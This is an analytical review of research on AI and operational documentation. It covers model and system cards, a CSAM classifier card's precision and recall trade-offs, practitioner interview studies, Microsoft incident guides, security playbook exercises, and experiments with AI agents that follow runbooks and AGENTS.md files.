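A longer card may reflect a more careful developer, but outsiders can't necessarily verify the results in it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google on how its models compare and on contamination, meaning whether a model had already seen the test questions in training. It also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some relied on Anthropic's internal testing software, on very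 large computing budgets, or on settings that the public version of the model doesn't offer. Similar practices are common at other companies.

Adding words to a claim doesn't make it more accurate without better evidence. A developer that saw one failure in 1,000 prompts could write 50 pages about it without narrowing the range of plausible failure rates. Long cards also contain more statements that can be wrong. Length doesn't show that anyone uses a card, either. Campsie and colleagues note that Mowshowitz's reviews of individual cards are often as long as books, which they take as a sign that the cards are hard to digest. An engineer handling an incident would not have time to read a document that long.

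*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* argues that developers should focus less on writing longer reports and more on showing the public clearly which evidence supports each claim. Some researchers have proposed checklists that would help. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists six kinds of context that a reader needs to judge an evaluation: who did it, what it covered, how they did it, what access and resources they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) is narrower and compares three developers' reports with a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk. Unlike a count of section headings, checklists like these at least cover how a developer reached a result.

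### A card that helps operators choose a threshold

In November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a much narrower system, an image classifier that detects possible child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Platforms already use digital fingerprints to find copies of known images, while the classifier is for new images, including AI-generated ones, that match no fingerprint. OpenAI offers it free to organizations it has vetted, which must be able to review the images it flags and report abuse to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

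The classifier estimates how likely an image is to show abuse. The platform has to choose a *threshold*, the score above which it sends an image to a human reviewer. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless images. The trade-off is between *recall*, the share of abusive images that the classifier flags, and *precision*, the share of flagged images that are abusive.

Suppose a platform receives a million images a day, of which 100 are abusive. These numbers are invented to show how the choice works.

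| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive images flagged (recall) | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Harmless images flagged | 1,000 | 100 |
| Images for reviewers to check each day | 1,090 | 170 |
| Precision | 8% | 41% |

If its reviewers can check only 200 images a day, the platform has to use the high threshold and miss 30 abusive images a day instead of 10, unless it hires more reviewers. The table shows how many images they would have to handle. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) say in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that OpenAI's card has substantial detail on the trade-off between precision and recall. A platform needs that information to make this decision.

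However, the platform can't assume it will get the precision measured in a test. If half the images in a test set were abusive, the low threshold in the example would have a precision of 99.9%, compared with 8% on the platform. The classifier would be equally good in both places, but harmless images on the platform outnumber abusive ones by about 10,000 to one. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that OpenAI explains this problem in the card. Recall transfers better, as long as the platform's images resemble those in the test.

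Results from real use are therefore especially useful. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same amount of abuse. A team would check about 520 flagged images instead of 1,000, and each flag would be almost twice as likely to be correct. At one early partner, the AI media company fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At another, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These outcomes aren't equivalent, but the difference is a good reason for each platform to test the classifier on its own traffic before choosing a threshold.

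OpenAI also broke down its results by age, race and sex. The main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so it was between two and a half and four times as likely to miss abuse of Black children. An auditor would read this as evidence of unequal protection, while an operator would have reason to be wary of a threshold that looks fine on average and to keep other ways of finding abuse, such as user reports. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that other developers of such classifiers publish no cards, so nobody can tell whether theirs are better or worse.

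Most of the praise for the card comes from people who had campaigned for one. ROOST, which makes free online-safety software, worked with OpenAI on the launch. Camille François of ROOST and Margaret Mitchell, the lead author of the original model card proposal, co-wrote both the article praising the card and an earlier one calling for such cards. Their account of the contents may still be accurate, and they are open about the weaknesses that OpenAI disclosed. But it is too early for evidence that the card helps platforms choose better thresholds.

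A platform still needs a runbook alongside the card, with procedures for reviewing an image, recording the decision, handling an appeal and filing a report. ROOST's review tool, Coop, provides many of the tools for this. It also has a space for a model card for every outside classifier that connects to it, and the space stays visibly empty if the developer hasn't written one. Operators can then see the developer's evidence, or the lack of it, in the software where they do their reviews.

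OpenAI could write a card for both audiences partly because the classifier has one task and its users face the same decision every day. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no single threshold to set, but its developer could still do something similar for particular decisions. For example, it could tell business customers how often a safety filter blocks harmless requests at each setting.

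### What these studies measure

Content analyses measure what developers disclose. The presence of a limitations section in a card shows that the developer wrote one, but not whether it covers the right limitations or whether the model is safe to use. The Foundation Model Transparency Index also measures disclosure. Academic researchers score companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, so a company could score well by openly describing a dangerous model.

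Linking these scores to later harm would be difficult even with good records of incidents. Popular models tend to have longer and fuller cards, but they also have more users and therefore more chances for incidents. A simple comparison could easily find more incidents among models with better cards. Researchers would have to compare models with similar levels of use and similar kinds of risk, which none of these studies tried to do.

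The experiment by Liang and colleagues tested whether a card changes what people do, but it measured downloads. The 29% increase could mean that more users found a model that suited their purpose, or that a well-written card persuaded them to trust a flawed one. An effective warning might reduce downloads by turning away people who were about to use the model for something it does badly. To find out which of these happened, the team would have had to track how people used the 42 models after downloading them.

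## Interviews and lab studies of people who write and read AI documentation

Researchers have interviewed people who write and use AI documentation, and tested some of them in labs, to learn why developers leave sections of a card empty and whether anyone reads the completed ones, which counting sections can't show. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed ways of documenting AI and 22 empirical studies. Most of the documents involved are for people who will build something with a dataset or a model, such as a colleague on another team. These documents fall between auditor documents and operator documents, so the findings don't apply directly to either.

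### Four routes to better governance

Winecoff and Bogen identify four ways documentation might improve AI governance. The most obvious is by informing people downstream. A team that learns how a dataset was collected can decide that it doesn't suit their purpose. Documentation can also help people work together, since engineers, lawyers and designers who rarely meet can start from the same description. It may prompt ethical reflection in the reader, or in the writer, who has to answer questions about whom the system might harm. And it may improve development generally. People who have to justify a choice may choose more carefully, new staff may learn faster, and auditors get a record of decisions they couldn't recover by inspecting the finished system.

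Each route needs several things to go right. For a warning to change a user's decision, somebody has to know about the problem, write it down correctly and keep it current. The user has to find the warning, understand it and have the authority to act on it. If each of the six steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the warning would change a decision only about 26% of the time. The 80% is invented, but the example shows how documentation can have a small effect even when the theory behind it is reasonable.

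Winecoff and Bogen found limited evidence linking documents directly to better governance. For most of the 37 frameworks, the only test was that someone had filled in the form for a real or hypothetical system. About half of the empirical studies took place in a lab, about a third looked at people's ordinary work, and the rest examined published documents. In one of the encouraging studies, members of Wikipedia communities made better-informed decisions about a system's design after discussing its documentation together. But even a clear improvement in governance would not show whether fewer people were harmed.

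### Writers who gain little from a good document

For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company, twice each, in the summer of 2020. They don't name the company, but four of the five researchers worked at Microsoft. Between the interviews, they asked each person to document a dataset from their recent work by answering 51 questions from *Datasheets for Datasets*. This template, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, covers how people made a dataset, what it contains and what others should use it for.

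The researchers analyzed 11 completed forms, and only one was consistently detailed. Its writer spent five to six hours on it, while the others took between 30 minutes and three hours. Many people answered the first part of a question and ignored the request for details. When they didn't know an answer, they often left it blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one person checked an answer with somebody else. Five people said there were no tasks for which others should avoid using their dataset. A reader might find that reassuring, but the writers may just not have thought of any.

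One participant said, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." The exercise was not part of anyone's job, and the researchers used the whole template even though its creators recommend adapting it. Heger and colleagues therefore warn against treating the results as a test of datasheets. People probably put more effort into documents that matter.

Practitioners elsewhere had similar complaints. For *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 people in 11 countries. Twelve worked at AI platform companies, eight at big technology companies and four at consulting firms. All were already working on documentation, so they were probably keener on it than most of their colleagues. Even so, some said it did not count toward promotion, and a startup founder called it a "luxury".

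If writers gain nothing from writing a good document, its quality depends a lot on who happened to write it and how busy they were. A model card with little detail is then only weak evidence that a developer is careless about safety.

People seem to put more effort into documentation for outside readers. All but two participants in Heger's study chose datasets that would stay inside the company. One participant said that the full form "might be too heavy for an internal dataset", but that an external one would need answers "as extensively as possible". This supports the argument that writing for skeptical outsiders makes a document more informative. Winecoff and Bogen found that organizations tend to give documentation low priority unless a regulation requires it or a client asks for it.

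However, the same outsiders can make writers defensive. Another participant thought documentation was useful if it would "keep me out of trouble and keep me from being interrupted". The first is a reason to write for auditors, and the second is a reason to write for colleagues. A writer worried mainly about trouble may record that the legal team approved a dataset but leave out a doubt about its quality. Heger's participants did focus on whether they had permission to use a dataset, and paid less attention to whether using it was a good idea.

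Incentives are probably better for runbooks, because an engineer who writes one may be on call the next time the service fails. Similarly, one team in Heger's study had built a model on a valuable dataset that turned out to be useless because nobody had recorded its origin. The team then started writing short datasheets without being told to.

But people who write for themselves leave out what they already know. Many of Heger's participants didn't explain their terms or tools, and one admitted that a stranger might not be able to follow their notes. A runbook with these gaps could work well for its own team for years and then confuse a new employee. An outside assessor might also rate it lower than it deserves.

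### Details from memory and from other documents

Engineers often write documentation after the work is finished, when they have forgotten some of the details. Winecoff and Bogen report that reconstructing them takes a long time and produces errors. At large companies, Chang and Custis found staff trying to document old models whose owners had changed teams or left. In one case, a model had changed many times within a few months and its owner had already gone. Some of their interviewees avoided this problem by keeping rough notes as they worked and tidying them at the end of each stage.

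Writers in a hurry may also copy text from a document about a different system. Winecoff and Bogen do not say how often this happens. The copied text resembles the template text that Liang and colleagues found in Hugging Face cards. It is arguably worse than a blank, because readers can see from a blank that information is missing but may mistake copied text for a finding about the current model.

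Both habits can affect runbooks. A team launching a new service might adapt an old service's runbook and leave in a command that no longer works. Somebody will probably discover the mistake when they follow the instructions, though perhaps during an outage. A false sentence in a card may survive much longer, because readers can rarely test it by acting on it. Runbook writers can also reconstruct the sequence of events from logs and chat messages, but they have less evidence to help them recall why someone chose a particular threshold.

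Software can keep some details current, such as the size of a dataset or the version of a program, but people have to write down the reasons for a decision because software can't easily recover them. Winecoff and Bogen point out that the information most important for managing risk may therefore be the most likely to go out of date. Operator documents have the same weakness, as GitLab's unexplained 30-minute alert threshold shows.

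In one study in the review, practitioners misunderstood how bias could arise in their work and wrote that it wasn't relevant. A content analysis might count that statement as a discussion of bias.

### A tool for writing model cards

In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) first measured how far 132 published documents differed from the original model card proposal by checking each against 22 yes-or-no questions. The documents were 50 model cards from Hugging Face, 24 from GitHub, 28 from companies and, for comparison, 30 model descriptions that did not claim to be model cards.

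For 18 of the 22 questions, fewer than half of the documents had the information. Only 32% described situations in which people should not use the model, and 35% discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% gave concrete measurements to support an ethical point. The Hugging Face cards were about as informative as the documents that weren't model cards, so the label alone had made little difference. Company cards and those on GitHub, where developers had chosen the format themselves, tended to be more complete.

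Bhat and colleagues suspected that developers were treating documentation as an afterthought, so they built DocML, a tool that works inside the notebooks where data scientists write and run code. It shows the sections of a model card beside the code, explains what belongs in each, and warns the writer about empty sections before exporting the card. It also links sections of the card to the code they describe.

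The researchers tested DocML on 16 people who had each shared at least one model, though only five had used notebooks professionally. Eight participants, chosen at random, used DocML, and the other eight worked without it. All 16 learned about the model card proposal beforehand. Each then received a notebook with a poor model card. The researchers had deliberately made the card contradict the notebook about the software library, the model's settings and a description of the data. In two tasks of about 20 minutes each, participants chose a model and completed its card, then built a new model and updated the documentation.

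| Result | With DocML (8 people) | Without DocML (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People who added something about ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Planted errors corrected | 9 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| People who kept the notebook's text and the card consistent in the first task | 6 | 2 |

The result on ethics is suggestive but could easily be luck. If exactly three of the 16 people were going to write about ethics whichever group they joined, all three would land in the DocML group 10% of the time. To pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance, at least five of the eight DocML users would have had to add something about ethics, with nobody in the other group doing so. The additions were also modest, as two of the three people mainly noted that the model used race and ethnicity as inputs.

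The planted errors are more relevant to claim accuracy. DocML users corrected no more of them than the other group did, and the two groups together left 29 of the 48 uncorrected. The researchers had encouraged everyone to improve the card's accuracy but had not mentioned any errors, and time was short. So a reminder to fill in every section can make a card broader without making it more accurate, and counting sections would still have put the DocML cards ahead.

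The tool did help with consistency. Without it, most people corrected the card and left the old text in the notebook. Winecoff and Bogen cite the experiment as evidence that people make more errors when they document with separate tools. The experiment supports that claim for mismatches between notebook and card, but not for the planted errors. Links between text and code could be even more useful in a runbook, which can become dangerous when somebody changes the system and forgets to update the instructions.

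### Readers who notice problems but don't know what to do

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, ran an experiment on readers that comes closer to testing a document's causal effect. Boyd gave data scientists and machine learning engineers an unfamiliar dataset and a hypothetical facial recognition problem, then asked them to think aloud as they worked. One group also received a datasheet Boyd had written, which covered the data's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance.

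Boyd looked separately at whether people noticed an ethical issue, how they worked out what it involved, and how they decided what to do. People with the datasheet noticed issues earlier and more often, and relied on it heavily to work out the details. According to Winecoff and Bogen, they were also more likely to raise concerns unprompted. But people without the datasheet often recognized similar concerns once the researcher prompted them, and both groups struggled to make a concrete plan.

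So the datasheet seems to have worked partly by reminding the engineers of things they could have thought of themselves. A well-timed question from a colleague might have had some of the same effect, though the datasheet can still help a team that has no colleague who asks. This suggests that a document needs to offer more than a list of concerns, which most of the published cards that Mehraj and colleagues studied did not. Runbooks are stronger here because they tell people what to do.

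The results of Boyd's experiment are probably optimistic for two reasons. First, participants had a better datasheet than most readers would get. Heger and colleagues point out that research on readers has assumed good documentation, which the participants in their own study rarely produced. Second, nobody in Boyd's experiment had to persuade a manager to delay a product. Winecoff and Bogen found that practitioners who identify an ethical problem at work often have too little influence to change the system.

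Winecoff and Bogen describe a lab study by Crisan and colleagues, *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), in which people without technical training used documentation to judge a model's risks. A significant proportion of them could not correctly identify the model's basic purpose. One participant expected to lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds of searching for information, which suggests that similar readers may give up on system cards that take hours to read.

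Crisan and colleagues' alternative was an interactive card, in which readers can, for instance, open a section for more detail. Winecoff and Bogen conclude from this and two related studies that interactive documents can improve understanding, especially among people without technical training. Letting readers try a model themselves and see how it responds seems particularly helpful. But a badly organized interactive document can overwhelm people, and experts in different fields may want different information. When one team designed documentation for health data, machine learning experts cared most about what was in the dataset, while healthcare experts wanted to know about the diagnoses and how the dataset had been put together.

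Interactivity could be a nuisance for an operator in an outage, since it adds clicks before the next step. GitLab's preference for short runbooks makes sense for such readers, but a short document can still fail if the reader doesn't recognize which problem it covers.

### Readers who ask a colleague

Many people don't rely on the document. One of Heger's participants complained that colleagues glance at a wiki page and then book a meeting to ask about what's on it. Another had tried to get as much information as possible from a colleague who was about to retire. Someone who worked with clients told Chang and Custis that most of them were "the kind of people who call tech support before reading docs".

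Asking a colleague instead of relying on the documentation is often sensible, because a colleague can explain which parts of a page are out of date and answer questions the writer didn't foresee. But this habit makes documents a poorer guide to how an organization will perform. A team with terrible runbooks may respond well because two experienced engineers remember what to do, much as at GitLab in November 2024. The same team could become much slower after those engineers leave, even if the documents don't change. Anyone using runbooks to predict time to mitigate should therefore also ask about staff turnover and who is on call at night.

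Readers of auditor documents usually have less chance than readers of operator documents to ask the developer about anything unclear. Winecoff and Bogen note that a company using another developer's model may find it difficult or impossible to reach the people who built it. The company then has to rely on the model card, even when it contains a vague sentence that one of the developer's employees could quickly clarify. Regulators and embedded assessors may be able to ask, but most members of the public can't.

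### How much applies to frontier developers

A more recent and much larger body of research covers responsible AI work in industry. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies up to August 2025, covering documentation among many other practices. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and only two used controlled experiments.

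People have little reason to invent stories about neglecting their own paperwork, so the complaints in these interviews are believable. But interviews can't establish how often writers copy text or leave out a known problem, and people may not mention practices that embarrass them or their employer.

The oldest findings may also be too pessimistic now. Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI work has become more professional and that companies increasingly use tools such as documentation. Practitioners still often lack training, support from their organization and guidance that fits their product. Repeating Heger's exercise today might well produce better forms, though probably not all of them would be good.

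The findings are harder to apply to a system card for a frontier model, because none of the individual studies described here observed a frontier developer's staff writing one. Public scrutiny gives those writers a stronger incentive than an engineer has when filling in an internal form. They also have to combine results from many teams before a release date, so they have more chances to reuse old text or misunderstand another team's test. A researcher with access to the drafts could compare the testers' original notes with the published card and count how many findings the writers changed or dropped.

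## Incident records and experiments on runbooks

Interviews can reveal why people neglect a runbook, but not how much time a good one saves. Incident records are better for that, because large software companies log when each incident began and when its effects stopped. Researchers can then compare how long incidents lasted with and without a runbook. Much of the published work comes from Microsoft, which calls its runbooks troubleshooting guides. Shetty, Bansal and colleagues (2022) counted more than 50,000 of them in *AutoTSG*, and over 60,000 engineers use them every month.

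### From alert to update

Mao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *StepFly*, describe a real Microsoft guide for cases where a large online service becomes less available. An automatic alert opens an incident, and the engineer on call finds the guide and starts the diagnosis:

1. The engineer searches the service's logs for the main error behind the drop. The search query is 51 lines long, and the engineer has to fill in 11 details from the incident report.
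2. The engineer compares the error with a list of known problems. If it is on the list, the diagnosis is complete.
3. If not, the engineer checks whether a team was releasing new code at the time. If the error comes from a file that somebody has just changed, the recommended mitigation is to roll back the change.
4. Otherwise, the engineer compares the service's availability with that of another service it depends on. If the two fell together, the incident goes to the other service's team.

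If these steps don't reveal the cause, an engineer has to investigate without the guide. After a rollback, someone needs to check that the service has recovered, because the new code may not have caused the problem. Anyone who found a missing or incorrect step should update the guide, though this is easy to put off once the incident is over.

A correct guide can still waste time. One guide that Mao and colleagues studied has the engineer make three checks, the last of them on another service, but that service was the cause in about 73% of the incidents they analyzed for the guide. The checks don't depend on one another, so several engineers could do them at once, or one engineer could start with the most likely cause. About 46% of the 92 guides in the study had steps that could be done at the same time.

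### Microsoft's incident records

*How to mitigate the incident?* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) examined two years of records from 18 large Microsoft services. Only 27.2% of incidents had a guide on record, and 36.2% of those occurred at least twice. On average, engineers spent about 36.3% of mitigation time finding the right guide. When mitigation takes three hours, that is about 65 minutes of searching, during which the quality of the instructions makes no difference.

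Jiang and colleagues built a search tool that matches the description of an incident to past guides, and its top suggestion was correct for 80.3% of incidents. If the tool made the search instant in those cases and didn't help in the rest, mitigation time would fall by about 29%. The actual reduction would be smaller because engineers would have to check each suggestion.

A guide can be on record without anyone having read it, so Shetty and colleagues checked whether engineers had clicked through to a guide during the incident. Over four months, they linked more than 4,000 guides to 17,000 incidents this way. A click doesn't prove that the engineer followed the instructions, but it is better evidence of use than the record alone.

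Engineers used some guides far more than others. About 47% of the guides had links to at least two incidents and 8% to at least ten. The most linked guide had 184. Only 30 guides had links to outages, the most severe of Microsoft's four incident levels, while 1,893 had links to incidents one level down. Outages are rarer, and Shetty and colleagues suggest they need deeper analysis. This fits the concern that runbooks are weakest for the rarest and most severe events.

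Shetty and colleagues measured time to mitigate only for incidents at the two most severe levels, for which the on-call engineer gets an immediate alert. These incidents took an average of about 13 hours to mitigate when someone had opened a guide and 19 hours when nobody had, a difference of six hours, or 32%.

The same team classified 428 pieces of feedback that engineers had left on 394 guides. Of these, 367 came with a thumbs-down.

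| Main subject of the feedback | Share |
|---|---|
| Missing information | 32% |
| Broken links | 13% |
| Incorrect information | 11% |
| Hard to read | 10% |
| Poor formatting or navigation | 10% |
| Empty page or placeholder text | 7% |
| Out of date | 7% |
| Not relevant to the problem | 4% |
| Other | 5% |

Only 7% of the feedback was explicitly about old content, but broken links and incorrect commands can also be signs of age, and the three categories together make up 31%. The table doesn't show what share of all guides are bad, because people with a complaint are more likely to leave feedback. In a separate internal survey, though, Microsoft's developers ranked the quality and coverage of guides as the worst of 19 aspects of being on call.

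Mao and colleagues had reviewers check their 92 guides line by line and found a different main weakness. Unclear or imprecise instructions accounted for 37.4% of the problems. Some steps didn't describe the action to take, and others depended on a condition nobody could measure. For example, a step might apply only when errors are "high", with no number given. Another 27.2% of the problems involved database queries, which often had a fixed time range the reader would need to change. An engineer in a hurry might run such a query unchanged, see no errors and wrongly conclude that the service was fine.

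### When easy incidents make guides look good

The guides may not account for all of the six-hour difference. Teams tend to write them for failures they have seen before, and a familiar failure is easier to fix even if nobody opens the guide.

This can be misleading. Suppose, for example, that guides have no effect, and that recurring incidents take one hour to fix while novel ones take four. Out of 100 incidents, engineers have guides for 60, all of them recurring.

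| | Recurring incidents (1 hour each) | Novel incidents (4 hours each) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a guide | 60 | 0 | 1 hour |
| Without a guide | 20 | 20 | 2.5 hours |

The guides save no time, since recurring incidents take an hour with or without one. The apparent saving of 1.5 hours per incident, or 60%, comes from a comparison that also includes non-recurring incidents.

A less extreme version could produce Microsoft's figures. Suppose again that guides have no effect, and that recurring incidents take 13 hours to fix and novel ones take 25. If all the incidents with a guide are recurring, but only half of those without one are, the two groups will average 13 and 19 hours. A severe and unfamiliar failure could plausibly take about twice as long to fix as a familiar one.

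Other biases can make the saving look smaller than it is. An engineer who already knows the solution may not open the guide, which adds quick repairs to the group without one. And the longer an incident lasts, the more likely somebody is to open a guide. The true saving could therefore be larger or smaller than six hours.

Comparing repair times for a recurring failure before and after a team wrote a guide for it would help show the guide's effect, though engineers also get faster with practice. A company could get better evidence by listing the failures that need guides and choosing at random which to cover first. This would do little harm, because the team couldn't write all the guides at once anyway.

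Other estimates have similar problems. *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's engineers mitigated incidents about 2.3 times as fast when there was a guide. The paper gives no count of the incidents compared and doesn't adjust for incident type. Google's 2016 book on site reliability engineering claims that repairs were roughly three times as fast with a playbook as with improvisation. It gives no data, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

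DORA, a research program at Google, surveys software professionals about their teams and has found that teams with better documentation tend to report better performance. This is a form of comparative prediction, and it covers many more organizations than the Microsoft studies. But the same person rates both the documentation and the team's performance, so someone who is happy at work may give both high scores. The questions also concern documentation in general, so a team with excellent technical manuals and poor runbooks could still score well.

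### Security playbooks in surprise exercises

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by staging the incident themselves. For *How Ready is Your Ready?* (2022), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues worked with two organizations that guarded valuable trade secrets but had never used playbooks. Twelve employees each wrote two playbooks, one for an attacker who guesses passwords and one for an attacker who logs in with stolen ones. They followed two planning frameworks backed by the US government, one that produces a flowchart and one that produces mainly text.

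Each playbook took a little over half an hour to write, and outside experts judged 11 of the 24 too thin for real use. Many left out steps that seemed obvious to the writer, such as ruling out a routine login by an administrator. The lowest-scoring ones also lacked essential contact information. One had its steps in the wrong order, so a responder could have missed evidence needed later.

Stevens and colleagues then chose two playbooks that the experts had rated highly, and one of the organizations adopted them. Over the next few months, an insider working with the researchers staged three attacks without warning.

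| Exercise | Responder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019: password guessing | Two experienced staff | Noticed in 10 and 12 minutes and traced the attack within another hour |
| December 2019: password guessing | One junior | Noticed after 14 days and reported the cause 335 hours after the attack began |
| January 2020: stolen login | One experienced employee | Finished in 65 minutes |
| January 2020: stolen login | The same junior | Had not noticed after 11 days |
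| March 2020: stolen login, with revised playbooks | The same junior | Noticed in 3 minutes and responded in 90 |
| March 2020: stolen login, with revised playbooks | A new junior | Noticed in 5 minutes and responded in 104 |

In the first exercise, the alert appeared on the junior's screen at least 19 times. The junior had the playbook but didn't know what the alert would look like on a new dashboard, and so couldn't use the rest of the instructions. The experienced staff did well but mostly credited their own knowledge. One said that after a certain point the playbook "just slowed me down".

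After the second exercise, the staff rewrote the playbooks. They added exact commands, click-by-click instructions, a table of contents and lists of what to report to whom. They also talked through both attacks as a group, and managers encouraged juniors to ask senior colleagues for help.

The improvement in March was dramatic, but it is impossible to tell how much of it came from the text. The playbooks, the practice and the mentoring all changed at the same time, and the returning junior had good reason to watch the dashboard more carefully. The newcomer's result is more persuasive because they had joined only two weeks earlier and had not done the previous exercises. But the newcomer had received training, and no other newcomer tried the old playbook for comparison. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first real-world test of such playbooks, whereas hospitals had already tested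 surgical checklists on thousands of patients.

The exercises also suggest that it is risky to judge an organization by its runbooks. Experts had rated these two playbooks among the best, yet a junior employee failed twice while using them. An outside assessor would probably learn more from one surprise exercise than from reading them, especially if the least experienced person on the rota had to respond.

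### An AI agent that proposes corrections

AI agents can now help keep runbooks current. For *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) gave an agent to a team of eight on-call engineers at Amazon Web Services for 17 weeks. When a ticket arrived, the agent searched the runbook and the system's logs, then posted a suggested diagnosis, typically within 36 seconds.

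After eight weeks, the agent also began comparing its original suggestion for each resolved ticket with what the engineer had done, and proposing runbook edits to address any differences. The engineers decided whether to make the changes.

D'Antonio and Xie say that the team resolved incidents faster. But adding up their weekly figures gives a different picture.

| | First 8 weeks: diagnosis only | Last 9 weeks: diagnosis and proposed edits |
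|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Average time to resolve an automatic alarm | 4.2 days | 4.7 days |
| Average time to resolve a customer's ticket | 7.8 days | 9.6 days |
| Runbook changes | 28 | 21 |
| Runbook changes per 100 tickets | 36 | 14 |

Resolution times did fall during the later weeks of the first phase, but they were higher on average in the second. Engineers also made fewer changes to the runbook after the agent began to propose them. (D'Antonio and Xie give 28 as the number of changes in the whole study, but that matches only the first phase. The weekly figures add up to 49.)

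These results don't show that the agent did any harm. The team was handling about 17 tickets a week in the second phase, up from about 10, so it had less time for each ticket and for paperwork. One incident can also create several tickets. The main weakness is the lack of figures from before the agent arrived, so nobody can say whether it helped. The engineers liked the agent, but D'Antonio and Xie concede that their figures don't prove it led to more or better updates.

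The runbook and related documents grew from about 61,000 words to 82,000 during the study. The growth may mean better coverage, or just more text to search in an emergency. The agent struggled where the runbook had nothing relevant. When an undocumented software library caused a fault, the agent found a loosely related page that wasn't much help. An engineer solved the problem by intuition and then wrote the missing page. On another occasion, the agent proposed adding a step to check a log file that didn't exist, and a human reviewer rejected the proposal.

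### AI agents that follow and write guides

Mao and colleagues went further and built StepFly, a system in which agents carry out the diagnosis. It converts a guide into a flowchart and prepares the guide's database queries in advance, and agents then work through the steps. The researchers tested it on 80 past incidents using 15 guides, and counted a run as successful only if the agent took the correct path through the guide and reached the correct conclusion.

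With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model, StepFly succeeded in 94% of runs, compared with 71% and 80% for two general-purpose agent designs. The general-purpose designs tended to stop halfway, carry out the wrong steps or write faulty queries. GPT-4.1 is far behind the best models of late 2026, so simpler designs may now need less help.

Experienced engineers had thoroughly rewritten all 15 guides before the test. The 94% therefore doesn't apply to ordinary guides, most of which Mao and colleagues considered unsuitable for automation without more work. All the agents used the rewritten versions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rewriting helped. Running the same agent on the old and new versions of each guide would be an easy way to find out.

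Microsoft has also deployed a prototype, which runs hundreds of times a week on incidents from more than 70 teams. Mao and colleagues say it has cut the median time to mitigate by about 34%, but don't explain what they compared it with. The prototype mainly reads logs and other data, and engineers review its conclusions before they change anything. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how safely an agent would carry out the repair itself.

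Agents could make runbooks much easier to assess. A company could replay hundreds of past incidents, have an agent follow the relevant runbook each time, and count how often it reached the right diagnosis. An outside assessor could ask for that number without reading the runbooks. The replays would directly test the accuracy of the runbooks' claims, but only for the kinds of failure that had already happened.

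Agents are less impressive at writing guides. FixItFlow, a system built by Unnikrishnan and colleagues, writes them from engineers' comments on past incidents. It is supposed to copy every command exactly so that the model can't invent one, but the comments may include a command that didn't work or that suited only one incident. Of 26 engineers who rated the guides, 16 found them clear, 11 found them accurate, six found them complete and five were satisfied overall.

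### Instruction files for coding agents

Programmers have started writing operator documents for AI coding agents. Files like AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, kept alongside a project's code, contain instructions such as how to run the tests and which tools to use. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public projects with such a file.

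These files are much easier to test than ordinary runbooks. Researchers can give an agent the same task with and without the file, so differences in difficulty between incidents don't distort the comparison. Unlike an engineer, the agent doesn't remember its first attempt unless the researchers let it.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), an early study, reported that when agents had an AGENTS.md file, their median time to complete a task fell by 29%, from 98.6 seconds to 70.3. The median amount of text they generated fell by 17%.

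Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether instruction files helped agents solve more problems. They ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files, and on 300 tasks from popular projects that had none. AI models wrote files for both sets. Success rates were an average of 2.4% higher with the developers' files than with no file, and 0.5% and 2% lower with the AI-written ones, but these differences could all be chance. The developers' files did significantly better than the AI-written ones. Both kinds made the agents take more steps and raised costs, by 20% or more for the AI-written files.

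The instructions clearly changed the agents' behavior. Agents used a software installation tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. The instructions also led them to read more files and run more tests, but the extra work didn't produce noticeably more correct solutions. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that an agent couldn't learn from the project's other documents.

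Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar conclusion from 288 runs with two agents on 17 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one. OpenAI's Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. With so few tasks, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement, so it can't rule out a useful effect. But Khatri examined the attempts that nearly succeeded and found that the agents had made programming mistakes that knowing more about the project would not have prevented.

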